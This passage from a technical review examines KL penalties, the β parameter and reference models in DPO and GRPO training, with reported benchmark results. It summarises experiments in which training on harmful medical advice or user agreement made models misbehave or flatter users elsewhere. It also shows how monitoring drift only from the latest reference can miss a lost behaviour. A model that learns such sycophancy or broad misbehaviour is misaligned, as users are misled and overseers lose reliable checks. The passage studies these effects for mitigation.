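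For a simplified class of policies that adjust weights on fixed features, the researchers prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with resets need a number of steps that grows only polynomially with 1/ε. They acknowledge that real language models may behave differently. They also argue that DPO on freshly sampled answers is prone to coverage collapse if its reference stays fixed, because DPO has the same optimum as the penalised objective. This argument is less convincing, because their lower bound describes REINFORCE's path to the optimum, and another loss can reach the same optimum by a different path. The argument applies even less directly to DPO on flipped pairs, whose answers come from a fixed dataset.

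### Why some reasoning recipes dropped the KL term

DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, omits the KL penalty because such a model is supposed to move far from its starting point. ProRL, also from 2025, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference. Huang and colleagues recount that ProRL's developers found a penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow learning. Both recipes try to keep a fixed reference from holding the model back, but ProRL still limits how far the policy moves between resets.

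In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed penalty lowers performance. They trained three models with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on one attempt and within 16 or 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: one / many | Llama-3.2-3B: one / many |
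|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

The KL penalty lowered one-attempt accuracy on both models. It preserved some of the ability to find a solution within many attempts on Llama, but not on Qwen. Applying the penalty only to wrong answers raised Qwen's one-attempt score to 46.8, still below GRPO without a penalty. The main comparison has only one KL setting for each model, so a weaker penalty might have done better.

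Anchored Policy Optimization constrains the *support*, meaning the set of tokens that the policy can plausibly produce, instead of the whole distribution. The method lowers the probability of each token in a wrong answer and, at the same position, raises the total probability of the reference's eight most likely tokens, excluding the one being lowered. The policy can divide probability among these tokens in any proportion, so it can become confident without a penalty for departing from the reference's proportions. Wang and colleagues chose eight because, on a sample of mathematics solutions, the reference's top eight tokens included the correct next token 97.5% of the time, against 83.8% for the top token alone.

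The method is meant to revive good options that training has suppressed, but its effect on each token is proportional to the token's current probability, so it does little for a token whose probability is already near zero. The restriction to eight tokens could also be a problem for alignment instructions. If the reference almost never starts an answer in the way an instruction requires, the first token of that answer may not be among the eight.

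### Does a larger β mean more drift or less?

In the RLHF objective, a larger β keeps the best policy closer to the reference. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, instead warns that a high β causes excessive drift. Fu and Xue describe β as the strength of the constraint and also warn that a large β may let the policy move too far.

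Both effects exist, at different stages of training. Let g be the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. If training moves g directly along DPO's gradient, it grows at the rate

dg/dt = βσ(−βg).

At the start g is zero and the rate is β/2, so a larger β produces faster drift. Later, a larger β makes the margin βg grow sooner, so the rate falls while g is still small. The equation has an exact solution, βg + exp(βg) − 1 = β²t, where t is the amount of training in arbitrary units.

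| Amount of training, t | g with β = 0.01 | g with β = 0.1 | g with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 21.8 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 218 | 69 | 11.5 |

The largest β gives the most drift in short training and the least in long training. In practice, optimisers such as AdamW cancel much of the early effect, because they rescale updates when all gradients grow by the same factor. Varying β during training or between pairs can still change which examples have the most influence.

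Both kinds of experiment fit this account. Chai trained on about 300 pairs for only 120 steps. Liu and Cohan made three passes over 64,000 pairs and found that a smaller β led to larger changes in token probabilities. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised their Mistral-based model's AlpacaEval score from 14.0 to 16.3, but at 0.005 the score fell to 12.4 and Tulu 2 produced degenerate text.

Liu and Cohan's results also show why a weak constraint can help with switching. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.005 raised the share of unseen pairs for which the Mistral-based model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen answer from 72% to 77%. But the share for which the model was more likely to write the chosen answer rose from 50% to 70%, and an instruction can change behaviour only if it reverses which answer is more likely. The drawback was a large shift in a few tokens, especially the one that ends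 an answer, which made answers longer.

### Adjusting the strength during training

A single β may be too strong for some pairs and too weak for others. Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, chooses a value for each pair by estimating how a model trained with a slightly different β would treat it. The estimate requires no extra training. For each next token, the method takes the raw scores that the policy and the reference give it, f_θ and f_ref, and combines them:

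slightly smaller β: (1 + ε)f_θ − εf_ref

slightly larger β: (1 − ε)f_θ + εf_ref.

The first combination moves further from the reference, and the second moves back towards it. The method lowers β for a pair if the odds of the chosen answer rise steadily as β falls, raises β if those odds rise steadily as β grows, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

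On AlpacaEval 2.0, ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 40.3% for DPO. With a Mistral model, the rates were 35.6% for ε-DPO and 26.8% for DPO. ε-DPO also gave better results than TR-DPO for the same amount of drift. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, SimPO beat ε-DPO with the Mistral model (21.0% against 17.2%).

The reason for the gain is less clear. ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small margins, which Lee and colleagues say strengthens the training signal from confusing examples. But an earlier method, β-DPO, raises β when margins are large, and it also beat ordinary DPO, scoring 43.4% on Llama. Since nearly opposite rules both helped, some of the benefit may come from simply varying β, or from other differences between the training runs.

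Chai's DualLoop-DPO uses measured KL as feedback. A fast loop raises β on batches where the model is uncertain. A slow loop compares a running average of the KL divergence, K, with a target K* of 0.04, and updates the baseline:

β ← β exp(0.01 (K − K*)/K*).

If K stayed at twice the target, this rule would raise β by about 1% per step, or 3.3-fold over 120 steps. That would help if a larger β restrains drift. But Chai's own explanation is that a larger β amplifies updates and increases drift, in which case the rule would make drift worse.

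Two language-model judges preferred DualLoop-DPO's answers to those of DPO with a fixed β 86% of the time. They preferred them to ε-DPO's answers 77.5% of the time, averaging 91% for one judge and 64% for the other. But on safety prompts, the judges preferred the untrained model's answers to DualLoop-DPO's 69.5% of the time. All the training runs used one random seed, so the results are weak evidence for the controller.

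A separate KL penalty, as in HyPO, would make feedback simpler, because a developer can change its weight λ without altering the preference loss. CITA's λ sweep can't show which penalty strength is best, because the anchor in CITA's code doesn't penalise drift from the reference model.

### Measuring drift on prompts outside the preference data

A KL penalty on the training prompts opposes the changes that training is meant to make. A developer can instead apply the preference loss to the training prompts and the penalty to separate prompts where behaviour should stay the same.

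Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. They trained the model to give harmful medical advice, which can also make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They wanted to confine the bad behaviour to medicine, and had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the model's behaviour on other topics.

Adding these examples to the training data without extra weight slightly reduced good behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the intended medical behaviour. The two best trade-offs among the seven methods tested came from a KL penalty towards the original model, applied only to the protective examples, and from DPO on pairs of good and bad answers. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further but didn't eliminate it.

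In a second experiment, the small model Gemma-2b-it was trained to find greatest common divisors. Users who proposed an answer in the training data were always right, so the model learned to agree with users and began to confirm false claims on other topics. The protective data corrected false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples helped, but removing the part of each update that conflicted with the protective data worked best. The uncertainty was large, even with six training runs per method.

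The protective prompts have to resemble those where the behaviour at risk would appear. Only corrections of false claims about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with such claims. In a simpler test, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, then reversed the rule for words expressing positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding examples for one word from another category restored accuracy on that word but usually on little else. This test used extra training examples instead of a KL penalty, but a penalty applied to too few prompts could have the same weakness.

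Drift on the training prompts can still be a useful warning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) argues that a model's KL divergence from its original version, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets elsewhere. The paper also finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because it tends to find solutions closer to the original model. But a single number for the new task can't identify which behaviour the model is losing, so a developer who knows what to protect should test it directly.

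### Tracking KL and switching for each instruction

In the medical experiment, as in instruction switching, the model had to learn one behaviour in one context and keep another elsewhere. The experiment therefore supports the earlier suggestion that a developer who trains on strict pairs should also penalise drift on the same requests under the permissive instruction.

The best reference may also differ between instructions. A supervised model that already obeys the permissive instruction is a good fixed reference for protecting that behaviour. If the same model ignores the strict instruction, the developer needs to weaken the penalty on prompts with that instruction or reset the reference during training. None of these experiments varied the reference or the penalty between opposing alignment instructions.

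Resets need particular care when the reward ignores the instruction. In the earlier example, the log-odds of refusing are 2 under the strict instruction and −2 under the permissive one, and the reward is always 1 higher for refusing. With a KL weight of 1 and a reset after every round, each round adds 1 to both log-odds.

| | Refuses, strict | Refuses, permissive | KL from original, strict | KL from original, permissive |
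|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 rounds | 98% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| After 10 rounds | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.13 | 2.12 |

No single round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its latest reference under either instruction. A developer who monitored only this distance would see small, steady changes while the model stopped switching. Measuring KL from the *original* model under each instruction would reveal the drift, and the two refusal rates would show that the permissive behaviour had disappeared.
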